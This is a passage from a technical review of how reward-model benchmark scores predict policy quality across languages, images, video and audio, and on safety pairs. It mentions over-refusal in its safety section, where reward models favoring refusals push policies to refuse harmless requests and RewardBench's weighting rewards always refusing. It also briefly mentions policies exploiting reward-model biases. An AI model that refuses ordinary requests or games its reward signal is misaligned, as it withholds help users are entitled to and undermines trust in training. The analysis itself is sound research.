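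Translating answers into English before scoring them, instead of translating the training data, doesn't seem to work well either. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), this made the scores unreliable, probably because translation distorts what the reward model is meant to assess.

### Accuracy as a guide to those results

Wu and colleagues also measured how accurately each of the same six reward models classified held-out summaries in every language, which allows a small test of whether accuracy predicts output quality. They ranked the reward models by accuracy in a given language and compared that ranking with the ranking by win rate. The average Kendall correlation was 0.1, so the two rankings agreed on about 55% of pairs of reward models, compared with 50% expected by chance.

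German is the clearest example of accuracy failing to predict output quality. The English reward model was the least accurate of the six on German summaries, at 62.2%, and the German one was the most accurate, at 71.0%. But with PaLM-2-L as the judge, the English reward model selected the best German summaries.

The published win rates cover only six reward models, too few to show whether accuracy in English predicts output quality in other languages. When the win rates are averaged over the five other languages, the rank correlation between English accuracy and best-of-64 results is 0.60 with PaLM-2-L as the judge and 0.09 with GPT-4. For PPO, with GPT-4 as the judge, it is 0.60. None of these correlations is significant. These reward models also differ mainly in the language of their training data, while a developer choosing from a leaderboard compares models that differ in size, base model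 and much else.

### English labels for DPO

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, tested transfer on general instructions. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on each version. To see how the reward models affected a policy, they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate four answers to each of 10,000 prompts in a target language. They then trained the same Qwen model with DPO, using the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

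Labels from the English reward model improved the policy in all four languages, most of all in Spanish, where its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose by 9.3 percentage points. (The paper also gives an average gain of 9.5%, which is presumably relative, since it exceeds the gain in every language.) In Spanish, Italian and Korean, the English reward model's labels produced better policies than labels from a reward model trained in the target language. In Chinese, the two tied.

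This comparison favors English because the other reward models were trained on machine translations of the English data. It shows that translating the preference data was unnecessary, but a reward model trained on preference data that Korean speakers wrote and labelled might still do better than the English one.

The accuracy scores roughly predicted these results. On a translated RewardBench, the English reward models scored 2.6 to 6.0 points higher overall than their counterparts in each target language. Chinese was unusual because the English reward models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the Chat section but much higher on Reasoning. If section scores matter more than the average, this could explain the tie in Chinese, since the policies were tested on open-ended instructions, which are more like the Chat items. This is a guess, because the comparison covers only four languages.

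### *CROCO*'s results by language

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues repeated the DPO experiment with a much stronger English-trained classifier, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. They trained two policies, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B, on prompts in English and six other European languages. Each policy wrote 64 answers per prompt. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the answer closest to two standard deviations below the average score as the rejected one.

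The first column of results below shows how joint training in all seven languages changed EuroLLM's average on EuroEval, a set of tests covering knowledge, reading and grammar. The other columns show length-corrected win rates against the untrained policy on open-ended prompts, as scored by two judges.

| Language | EuroLLM, change on EuroEval | EuroLLM, Qwen3.6 judge | EuroLLM, Magistral judge | aya, Qwen3.6 judge | aya, Magistral judge |
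|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | 53.8 | 51.1 | 61.0 | 49.3 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | 58.4 | 55.2 | 66.3 | 53.7 |
| English | +0.3 | 54.9 | 56.9 | 55.5 | 47.4 |
| French | +0.8 | 58.3 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| German | +1.2 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Italian | −1.3 | 54.5 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 50.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | 57.0 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 54.9 |

EuroLLM's open-ended answers improved in every language according to both judges, by about as much in other languages as in English. Aya's EuroEval scores hardly changed. The published table shows seven small gains and seven small losses across single-language and joint training, although the paper's text describes 11 gains. EuroLLM's open-ended answers also improved in separate runs on Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh.

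How a developer uses the scores can matter more than how accurate they are. Zhang and colleagues also trained both policies to imitate the highest-scoring answers, with no rejected answers for comparison. This lowered aya's EuroEval average in every language. In Italian it fell by 10.5 points, whereas DPO with the same reward model had raised it by 0.6. In a Danish test, they compared DPO on a fixed set of labelled answers with online DPO, in which the reward model scores fresh answers throughout training. DPO on the fixed set raised EuroLLM's scores by about 0.6 points, while online DPO made almost no difference. They think the policy was learning to exploit the reward model's biases, but the test covered only one language and used fewer answers per prompt.

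A policy can also improve in a language for reasons that have little to do with how well the reward model judges answers in that language. When Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM only on English prompts and answers, its Danish EuroEval average rose by 1.8 points, more than the 1.0 it gained from training on Danish. The reward model scored no Danish answers in that run, so a gain in Danish does not prove that the reward model ranks Danish answers well. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), which covers nine base models and puzzles with checkable answers, describes a related effect. Rewarding models for reasoning in English led to better results than rewarding them for reasoning in the prompt's language, even in languages that were part of the training.

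Mixing languages within a pair adds another problem. In *CROCO*'s joint training, the prompt could match the language of the chosen answer or the rejected answer, or its language could be assigned at random. Matching the chosen answer worked best, and the other two options scored up to 4.7 points lower in French. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) scores groups of answers in several languages by their similarity to a reference answer. Raw similarity scores aren't comparable between languages, so the method subtracts a correction for each pair of languages before comparing the answers.

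### Different reward models, same policy

Testing whether benchmark scores predict output quality requires training the same multilingual policy with different reward models, and few studies have done this with modern ones. Anugraha and colleagues did so with two generative judges, their own mR3-Qwen3-14B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Multilingual-49B. Each judge labelled answers for DPO training of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on about 78,000 pairs in 69 languages. The table shows the policy's results before training and after training on each judge's labels.

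| Measure | Before training | mR3 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat win rate, English | 49.1 | 57.3 | 56.2 |
| Chat win rate, 23 languages | 39.1 | 45.2 | 47.0 |
| Regional and general knowledge, 44 languages | 65.0 | 68.8 | 66.1 |
| Olympiad mathematics, 38 languages | 40.2 | 44.0 | 42.4 |
| AIME competition mathematics, 55 languages | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Both judges transfer well to other languages. On chat in 23 languages, training with either judge raised the win rate by 6 to 8 points, and the choice of judge changed it by less than 2 points.

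The benchmark scores predicted some results but not others. mR3 scored almost 10 points higher than Nemotron on MM-Eval and about a point higher on RewardBench, while the two were nearly level on M-RewardBench. The mR3 policy also did better on knowledge and mathematics, possibly because the mR3 judge's training data included multilingual questions in both. But the Nemotron policy was better at multilingual chat, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. A developer who chose by any of the three benchmarks would have picked mR3 and ended up with the weaker multilingual chat assistant. A trial run in English might also have misled them, since the mR3 policy was slightly ahead there, though by less than the margin of error. These results come from a single pair of reward models.

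*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) compares more judges, but only in Norwegian. It tests whether a judge that writes clumsy Norwegian produces a policy that does too. The policy had already learned from a large amount of Norwegian text, and eight language models each served as the judge in reinforcement learning. The judges were given a good English answer to each prompt, which made grading easier.

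The judges' own fluency, scored automatically from 0 to 100, ranged from 39 to 84, while the policies all scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The correlation between the two was 0.07, probably because the policy learns only from its own answers, which are already fluent, and the judge only picks among them. Samuel and colleagues see no clear link between the policies' fluency and the judges' other Norwegian skills, but in their published figures the judges' scores on Norwegian writing tasks correlate at 0.77 with the policies' fluency. The policies differ so little that this hardly matters for fluency, but it suggests that better judges may still help a little. The study doesn't report how the choice of judge affected the helpfulness or accuracy of the answers, where one would expect a larger effect.

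### What a language-model judge adds to the uncertainty

Most of these results rely on a second language model to judge which answer is better, and that model may also be weak in the language. If its mistakes are random, they make real improvements look smaller. Suppose the trained policy's answer is better 60% of the time. With a judge that is right on 75% of comparisons, the measured win rate would be 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55%. With a judge that is right on only 60%, it would be 52%. The same improvement could then look like a gain of 5 points over 50% in Spanish and 2 points in Swahili, and a researcher might conclude that the reward model transfers badly to Swahili.

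Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. If the reward model and the judge both overrate long answers or phrasing translated from English, training will produce more of them and the judge will score this as an improvement. In *CROCO*, the reward model and one of the judges both come from the Qwen family. The Qwen judge gave aya an average win rate of 61% across the seven languages, while Magistral, from another company, gave it 52%. Shared preferences might explain the gap, but Magistral is also less accurate on M-RewardBench, at 78.9% against 90.8%, so random mistakes could have lowered its figure. *CROCO* has no human ratings that could distinguish between these explanations.

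Wu and colleagues collected human ratings in English and Spanish. For summaries, the ratings confirm that transfer works, but not that English reward models are better than native ones. Raters preferred the Spanish summaries that the English reward model selected 67% of the time, and those that the Spanish one selected 69% of the time. In a smaller experiment on chatbot conversations, the three kinds of judge disagreed widely about best-of-64 selection.

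| Reward model and language of the answers | PaLM-2-L | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reward model, Spanish answers | 65.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Spanish reward model, English answers | 59.1 | 50.7 | 71.4 |

The human figures come from about 100 comparisons each, so their margin of error is roughly 9 or 10 points. Even so, one judge finds that English transfers well to Spanish, while the human ratings suggest it may not help at all. Reward models usually differ from each other by much less than these judges do, so a ranking of reward models based on such results could easily change with the choice of judge.

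Native speakers are the natural check on output quality, but rating takes them many hours. For their main experiment, Samuel and colleagues hired five Norwegians to compare the fluency of 300 pairs of answers, which took each rater 15 to 20 hours. The raters preferred the reinforcement-learning policy over its own judge in 92% of comparisons, and over a version trained on translated answers in 67.5%. At the same pace, comparing eight trained policies with a common baseline on 100 prompts in one language would take each rater 40 to 53 hours.

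## Reward models for images, video and audio

A reward model has to process a photograph to judge whether an answer about it is right. Text-only benchmarks such as RewardBench can't test this. A vision-language model turns an image into a sequence of tokens and processes them together with the prompt's text. A reward model built on such a model can be a classifier or a generative judge, as with text.

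### Fluent answers about things that aren't there

*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a dog tied to a wooden bench by an orange leash. The question is what the main objects are. The better answer mentions the dog, leash, bench and grass. Both answers are fluent, but the worse one sounds more observant because it mentions an inscription on the bench, "WATSON BOWL", that does not exist.

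If a second photograph showed the bench with the inscription, the answer mentioning it would be the better one. A reward model that ignores images would give each answer the same score for both photographs, so it would get exactly one of the two items right. Real tests rarely pair images this way, so a reward model can score above 50% without using the image, for example by learning that very specific claims are often wrong. A score slightly above chance on an image benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the reward model uses the image.

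Researchers call an invented detail like this a hallucination. If a reward model scores hallucinations above accurate descriptions, training makes hallucinations more common, just as it makes needless refusals more common when the reward model favors them.

Giving the reward model the image doesn't help much if its training pairs are too easy. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small scoring layer on top of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, without changing the model itself. When the rejected caption came from a different image, the layer got 99% of its training pairs right but did worse than the untrained model on a separate benchmark. Such captions are usually about another subject, so the layer could reject them without checking details, and it also learned a bias related to length and style. Training worked better when the rejected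 caption was a copy of the right one with a fact changed, such as a red fence changed to blue.

### Two tests of answers about images

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) designed *VL-RewardBench* to be hard even for strong judges. They started with existing preference datasets covering hallucinations and general questions about images. Four small vision-language models each judged every pair three times, and the researchers kept the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong at least two times out of three. Human reviewers then discarded about three-quarters of these because the label was wrong, the image was poor or the answers differed only in style. That left 183 general pairs and 749 about hallucinations.

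The other 318 pairs test reasoning. Their questions come from MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, and MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems. Commercial models generated the answers, and GPT-4o drafted the labels, which people then checked.

The best of the 16 judges tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, averaged 62.5% and 62.4% over the three sections. Several large open models scored below 50%, but this doesn't show that they are worse than chance in general. The filter removed pairs that small models get right, so a judge that shares their mistakes scores lower than it would on ordinary pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models used for filtering, scored 19.1% on hallucinations. On randomly chosen pairs covering the same tasks, the Gemini models scored above 95%.

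VL-RewardBench's filter can even make a decent judge score lower than a nearly useless one. In tests by Laskar and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B scored 50.2% on the benchmark in English, while the tiny InternVL-3.5-1B scored 54.3%. On Multimodal RewardBench, which has no such filter, Gemma scored 63.3% and InternVL scored 47.4%.

Li, Wei and colleagues conclude that judge models make more errors on visual perception than on reasoning. GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9% of pairs in which an answer was wrong about whether an object was present, while the average error rate on reasoning was 41.8%. But the filter, which kept pairs that models failed, applied only to the general and hallucination pairs. These include the perception items but not the reasoning items, so the comparison is skewed toward higher error rates on perception.

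It may also explain why taking a majority vote over several answers from the same judge sometimes lowered its score. If a judge is right 40% of the time on an item and its errors are independent, a majority vote of five is right only 32% of the time. If it is right 60% of the time, the vote is right 68% of the time. GPT-4o improved from 60.3% to 62.7% with seven votes, while Molmo-72B lost 2.6 points with five votes.

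*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) has 5,211 items in six domains: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images. For the knowledge and mathematics items, one model answered each question ten times, and the researchers paired an answer that reached the right result with one that didn't. Using a single model keeps differences in style small. Specialists, hired at $250 an hour, then checked the right answers and rejected about 40% of them because the reasoning was flawed. These steps make the labels more trustworthy than those in the original RewardBench, where right and wrong mathematics solutions came from different sources.

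Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 72.0%, and GPT-4o scored 71.5%. All three got about 86 or 87% of the short questions right but only 63 to 64% of the general correctness items, which have long answers. Each short item pairs a right answer with a wrong one, so a judge can choose correctly by answering the question itself. Finding a major error in a long caption is harder, and closer to what a reward model has to do in training. People find it hard too. All three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct only 75% of the time, even after the researchers improved the instructions.

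### Judging text about a picture and judging the picture

A reward model that judges a caption checks the words against a picture that the user supplied. When the answer is itself an image, the reward model has to check the new picture against the request and also notice if the picture is ugly or distorted.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Omni-RewardBench, a benchmark with 3,725 items across nine tasks. In four tasks, the answers are text in response to a text prompt, an image, a video or a sound clip. In the other five, the answers are images, edited images, videos, sounds or 3D objects. Each item states a criterion in words, so one image can be better than another on visual quality but worse on relevance. Annotators could also call a tie. The researchers dropped 23% of the items because the criteria were too vague or too narrow, and a further 15% because annotators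 disagreed.

With ties included, guessing gets about a third of the items right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 66.5%, and GPT-4o scored 64.6%. But the overall score averages only the tasks a model can do, so Claude's leaves out the two audio tasks. On the seven tasks both models did, GPT-4o averaged 67.8%, ahead of Claude.

Reward models can score very differently on generated images and on text about images. HPSv2, a small scorer made for image generators, was the best at comparing generated images (73.7% with ties excluded) but got only 55.1% on text about images. Text-only scores are also a poor guide to scores on generated images. Skywork-R1V-38B, Gemma-3-27B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored 88.3% on the text-only items and were within 2 points of one another on text about images. On generated images, Skywork scored 55.1%, Gemma 68.5% and Claude 70.8%.

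Jin and colleagues also trained MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open model that accepts text, images, video and audio, on different kinds of preference pairs. The table gives its accuracy with ties excluded, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training pairs | Text only | Text about images | Text about video | Text about audio | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 66.1 | 71.6 | 69.8 | 58.5 |
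| Text only | 85.3 | 67.2 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 51.5 |
| Text about images | 85.8 | 73.7 | 77.9 | 74.3 | 47.6 |
| Generated images and videos | 59.8 | 55.4 | 59.7 | 63.5 | 67.8 |
| All of these | 85.8 | 72.8 | 79.5 | 75.5 | 67.1 |

Training on text-only pairs raised accuracy on text by 11 points but accuracy on text about images by only 1, well within the margin of error. Accuracy on generated images fell by 7 points, almost to chance, while accuracy on video and audio rose by about 5 points each. A developer who used only a text benchmark would have seen the large gain on text but missed the poor results on images. By contrast, *MSRL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on text judgments also improves a judge of images, though its method still ends with a stage of multimodal training.

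The evidence is most limited for audio, where all the generated sounds came from one generator, Tango. The models that could judge these sounds averaged 52.6%, barely above guessing. The version of MiniCPM-o trained on all the preference pairs reached 66.4%, although none of those pairs contained audio.

### Scores in 2026

The best published scores have risen a good deal since those first papers. *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports 85.6% on Multimodal RewardBench for a judge that writes its own grading criteria. The released version of the test is also slightly easier than the original, because it leaves out 500 items on which judges did badly. Those items came from a collection of hateful memes whose license prevented their release. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) gives the size of the released version as 4,711 items. Without the missing items, Gemini 1.5 Pro's original score of 72.0% would have been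 about 73.5%.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the broadest comparison in *You Only Judge Once*, covering six benchmarks, two of which they built. MR²Bench-Image has 240 prompts and MR²Bench-Video has 495 questions. In both, the reward model picks the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25%. The other four benchmarks use pairs of answers.

| Model | Kind | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | MR²Bench-Image | VideoRewardBench | MR²Bench-Video |
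|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | judge | 75.0 | 64.6 | 71.8 | 87.1 | 68.2 | 50.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | judge | 68.6 | 78.2 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 67.5 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judge | 70.5 | 82.4 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 63.2 | 49.7 |
| R1-Reward | trained judge | 71.4 | 82.2 | 80.6 | 58.8 | 61.2 | 44.9 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | critique, then a score | 51.0 | 67.1 | 85.0 | 45.0 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | classifier | 70.0 | 66.6 | 71.2 | 55.0 | 57.1 | 48.7 |
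| Yang and colleagues' Molmo2-4B | classifier | 82.2 | 73.2 | 92.4 | 62.5 | 66.3 | 50.7 |

Model rankings differ between benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 4.5 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on VL-RewardBench but 18 points lower on Multimodal RewardBench. MM-RLHF-Reward scores 85.0 on the MM-RLHF benchmark, which comes from the same project, but only 51.0 on VL-RewardBench. The MM-RLHF benchmark has just 170 items, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 points.

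GPT-5's 87.1 on MR²Bench-Image is far above every other score in the table, perhaps partly because GPT-5 wrote some of the answers. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote some, and its score isn't unusual.

For video, Yang and colleagues collected about 94,000 human comparisons of answers from 19 models. People's choices often formed loops, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. To get a consistent ranking, the researchers removed 22% of the links in the combined graph of preferences. With labels this noisy, it's hard to know how far above 50% a perfect reward model could score.

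Generated images remain difficult for reward models to judge. MMRB2, a successor to Multimodal RewardBench, includes image generation, image editing and reasoning. Li, Fan and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-32B, used as a judge, averages 64.6% on the benchmark's four tasks.

### Selecting answers about images

Li, Wei and colleagues tested whether VL-RewardBench scores predict how well judges select answers. Two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, each generated eight answers to every MMMU-Pro question, and six judges chose among them by comparing pairs. The judges' benchmark scores correlated with the resulting accuracy gains at 0.946 for Qwen2-VL and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision. Selection by GPT-4o, the strongest judge, raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 35.7% to 52.5%.

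This is better evidence than most of the multilingual studies offer. With six judges, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.58 to 0.99 and 0.40 to 0.99, so the relationship is very likely real. But the only outcome is performance on one reasoning test, MMMU-Pro, which also supplied some of VL-RewardBench's questions. A judge that can solve a problem will usually recognize the right solution, and GPT-4o is much better at such problems than the models whose answers it judged. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect how good each judge is at college-level questions. It provides little evidence on whether VL-RewardBench, which consists mainly of hallucination pairs, predicts how well a judge avoids hallucinated captions.

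Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *VILBENCH*, used a much stronger model, GPT-4o, to write up to 16 answers per question on five image benchmarks. Seven vision-language models, including GPT-4o, scored every step of each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers then selected answers using either the last step's score or the scores of all the steps.

Models that were better at answering questions weren't always better at selecting answers. The two abilities were correlated when selection used only the last step, but almost uncorrelated when it used every step. GPT-4o was the strongest of the seven at answering but did poorly as a selector with either method. Tu and colleagues suggest that it rates answers too generously. It was also grading its own answers, so if it misread an image when answering, it probably misread it again when grading. That would explain why it did so well in the MMMU-Pro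 study, where it graded answers from weaker models.

Their results for MathVerse separate questions that put most of the information in the text from those that put it in the image.

| How the answer was chosen | Mostly text | Mostly image |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer, no selection | 58.9 | 51.0 |
| Best score on the last step | 62.2 | 49.0 |
| Best score over all steps | 62.0 | 48.9 |

Averaged over the seven selectors, selection raised scores by about 3 points when the judge could rely mainly on the text and lowered them by about 2 when it had to examine the image. The differences are small, but they are consistent with judges rewarding well-written reasoning without checking it properly against the image. Selection also helped less on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, where only four of the selectors beat the single answer when they had 16 to choose from.

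Li, Fan and colleagues found that versions of their scoring layer with higher benchmark scores weren't reliably better or worse at picking the best of 16 answers. They tested many versions on 2,500 prompts, which covered captioning, mathematics, college-level and other hard questions. In one comparison, they trained two versions on separate halves of the altered captions, divided by whether another image model could detect the alteration. The two tied on the benchmark, but their accuracy at judging hallucinations differed by 6.4 points.

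The researchers had Qwen3-VL write captions, used automatic checks to label the mistakes, and retrained the scoring layer on these labels. The retrained reward model reduced the share of captions that mention an absent object by 5.1 percentage points compared with the original model's captions. It also raised the share of generated images that passed a check by 5.4 points. But its scores fell on every reward benchmark, so a developer choosing by benchmark would have rejected the more useful model.

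This fits Razin and colleagues' argument that a reward model should learn from the policy's own answers. It conflicts less than it seems to with the high correlations on MMMU-Pro, because the six judges in that study ranged from weak to strong, while these scoring layers are close variants of one another. Multimodal RewardBench could still identify a very bad one. A version trained to prefer human captions to the model's own scored 36%, well below chance, and consistently picked captions with more hallucinations. Malik and colleagues similarly found that an English benchmark could identify broken reward models but couldn't rank the rest.

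### Training with image-based scores

Yang and colleagues trained policies using GRPO with two kinds of classifier. The standard kind rereads the image for each answer it scores. Theirs reads the image once, followed by all the answers, and scores them all in a single pass. This saves a lot of computation because the image or video often takes up most of the input. It also lets the model compare each answer with the ones before it.

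Across the six benchmarks, the reward model that reads all the answers averaged 64.8% and the standard classifier averaged 54.0%. Both were built on Molmo2-4B with comparable training. The model that reads all the answers also trained the better policy. Reward rose steadily during training, and the policy gave much better open-ended answers without scoring lower on standard image tests. Training with the standard classifier was unstable and often failed to converge.

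With only two reward models, though, a benchmark has a 50% chance of ranking them correctly by luck. The classifiers also differ in more than accuracy. One reads the whole group of answers, so its scores may be better suited to GRPO's comparisons within the group. Which classifier does better on the benchmarks also depends on the base model. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the standard classifier was better on three of the four image benchmarks.

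Li, Fan and colleagues also trained a vision-language policy with one round of DPO on pairs made from its own answers. This reduced the share of captions with hallucinated objects by 3 to 6 percentage points without harming the policy's question answering. The result shows that preference training can make such a policy more accurate, but they didn't test whether benchmark scores predict which reward model would improve accuracy most.

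Training an image generator with a reward model carries a further risk, because the pictures can score higher while appealing less to people. This happened in the *Pref-GRPO* experiments, where the pictures became oversaturated. Testing the reward model's accuracy on pairs of ordinary images wouldn't have revealed the problem, because ordinary images aren't oversaturated.

These experiments all evaluate reward models on image-based benchmarks. They don't test whether a text-only score, such as one from RewardBench 2, predicts the quality of a vision-language policy trained with the reward model. The MiniCPM-o results make that doubtful, at least for a developer choosing between versions of one model, because text-only training barely changed how well MiniCPM-o judged text about images.

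### Images and 25 languages

A reward model for an assistant that discusses photographs in Turkish must handle both the image and the language. Laskar and colleagues tested this combination with MM-JudgeBench, a benchmark of more than 60,000 pairs. They built it by translating VL-RewardBench from English into 24 other languages, most of which are also in M-RewardBench, with Bengali and Kazakh added. They also translated a set of questions about charts.

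Gemini 3 Pro produced the translations. The researchers checked them with two automatic quality measures, retranslated poor items and removed those that stayed poor. A native Bengali speaker rated 300 translations and found no bad ones. For the other languages, human reviewers relied on samples translated back into English, which can hide clumsy wording.

The study tested 22 vision-language models as judges, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. The table below gives the results for eight of them. Its last two columns come from a translated version of Multimodal RewardBench, on which the study didn't run the most expensive models.

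| Judge | VL-RewardBench, English | All 25 languages | Kazakh | Multimodal RewardBench, English | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 80.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 76.7 | 75.7 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 71.2 | 73.2 | 71.2 | 67.0 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.6 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 65.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.9 | 62.2 | 58.5 | 63.2 | 52.1 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 62.0 | 58.8 | 53.3 | 61.7 | 51.0 |
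| Gemma-3-27B | 50.2 | 45.0 | 40.1 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.2 | 40.8 | 37.9 | 60.5 | 59.7 |

GPT-5 scores 81.7 in English, higher than the 75.0 that Yang and colleagues report for it on the same benchmark. Part of the difference is that they give the three sections equal weight, so the general questions count for more, and GPT-5 is weakest on those, at 61% across the languages.

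On VL-RewardBench, scores depend far more on the judge than on the language. The 22 judges lose an average of only 1.4 points outside English, while their averages range from 35% to 81%. Their English scores correlate at 0.99 with their averages over all the languages. As with M-RewardBench, such a wide range of ability almost guarantees a high correlation, even though some judges do much worse in particular languages. Gemma-3-27B falls by 10 points in Kazakh and InternVL-3.5-14B by almost 9.

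In Laskar and colleagues' table, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite does about as badly in English as in other languages, so the clearest case doesn't support their claim that some cheaper models do well in English and collapse in other languages. In their example of the dog and the bench, the model chose the right answer in English and the wrong one in French, but it did slightly better in French over the whole test.

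The small average loss on VL-RewardBench may be misleading for weaker judges, because a judge that is close to guessing in English has little accuracy to lose. InternVL-3.5-8B drops only from 53.8% in English to 52.6% in Kazakh on that test. On Multimodal RewardBench, it falls from 64.3% in English to 49.5% in Kazakh and 49.7% in Greek, which is effectively guessing. GPT-5's stability is more convincing because it starts well above chance.

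Average accuracy also doesn't show how much a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers. Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B have nearly the same multilingual average, 61.9% and 62.2%, but reversing the answers changes the smaller model's accuracy by 36 points, from roughly 80% to 44%, and the larger one's by only 2.5. The problem is worse outside English. For the InternVL-3.5 family, the average change is 16 points in English and 31 in the other languages. A developer who labels DPO pairs with a judge this sensitive to order, showing it each pair in only one order, would put many wrong labels into the training set.

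Translation quality matters more than these averages suggest. Qwen3-VL-32B's average fell from 68.8% to 64.4% when the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker translator, and to 58.1% when they used Flash-Lite. The order of the Qwen models stayed the same. A policy's own answers in Kazakh may be less fluent than Gemini 3 Pro's translations, so a judge could do worse on them than these tests indicate.

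The chart questions provide weaker evidence because they have no human labels. The researchers instead used GPT-5's choices as the standard and measured how often open models agreed with them. For most models, agreement was highest in English and lowest in Kazakh. In a sample of 300 items, at least two of three human evaluators agreed with GPT-5's choice 93.5% of the time.

Training on multilingual examples seems to help. After training on the translated Multimodal RewardBench, Qwen3-VL-8B beat its best prompting-only result on the translated VL-RewardBench by 10 points. The paper measures only ranking accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the improved judge would train a better Turkish or Kazakh assistant. All 22 models it tests are generative judges. On text-only tests in 2024, classifiers lost more accuracy outside English than generative judges did, but the paper doesn't show whether the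 same is true with images.

The images are the same in every language, so a Korean item may pair a Korean question and answers with a chart labelled in English or a street with English signs. A Korean user is more likely to photograph a Korean menu, which a judge that reads Korean prompts well might still misread.

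## What safety test pairs reward

A reward model can make two opposite mistakes about safety. It can score a harmful answer above a refusal, which pushes the policy trained on it toward harmful compliance, or score a refusal above a good answer to a harmless request, which pushes the policy toward over-refusal. A benchmark detects a mistake only if that mistake lowers the score on some of its items. Of the five benchmarks examined here, RewardBench and M-RewardBench test for both mistakes, RewardBench 2 and MM-Eval test only for harmful compliance, and Multimodal RewardBench tests for neither.

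### RewardBench's 740 pairs

In 490 of RewardBench's 740 safety pairs, the prompt is harmful and the chosen answer is a refusal. These prompts are 100 dangerous requests, 100 offensive ones, 136 questions from Do-Not-Answer and 154 from XSTest. The other 250 pairs use harmless XSTest prompts that contain an alarming word, and the chosen answer is a helpful reply.

A reward model that always scored the refusal higher would be correct on 490 of the 740 pairs (66%) regardless of the prompt, compared with 34% for one that always scored the helpful answer higher.

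Always preferring refusal does even better in the averages that Lambert and colleagues published. Their scores for each group of prompts fit the counts above (93.6% of 250 is exactly 234). But their safety averages for eight models can be reproduced only by swapping the weights of the two XSTest groups, probably a mistake, so that the 154 harmful prompts count as 250 and the 250 harmless ones as 154. With those weights, always preferring refusal scores 79% and always preferring the answer scores 21%. Seven of the 20 models in their main table score below 79% on safety, including Llama 3 70B Instruct at 69.2%.

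Lambert and colleagues use the eight models to illustrate three patterns of behavior. The table below shows their results, recalculated as one accuracy for the 490 harmful prompts and another for the 250 harmless ones.

| Model | Pattern | Published average | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | balanced | 92.2 | 92.2 | 87.2 | 89.7 |
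| Starling-RM-34B | balanced | 88.2 | 84.7 | 93.6 | 89.1 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | balanced | 83.9 | 81.4 | 90.4 | 85.9 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | favors refusing | 82.6 | 89.0 | 56.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | favors refusing | 76.3 | 86.3 | 41.6 | 64.0 |
| Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward | favors answering | 60.2 | 50.6 | 90.4 | 70.5 |
| UltraRM-13B | favors answering | 54.3 | 39.2 | 94.8 | 67.0 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | favors answering | 52.9 | 40.8 | 92.4 | 66.6 |
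| Always prefers refusal | – | 79.2 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always prefers the answer | – | 20.8 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The published safety averages for StableLM and Tulu are only 1.3 points apart, but StableLM prefers the refusal on 43% of the harmless prompts and Tulu on fewer than 10%. A developer worried about an assistant refusing ordinary questions would have a strong reason to choose Tulu, but could barely tell that from the averages.

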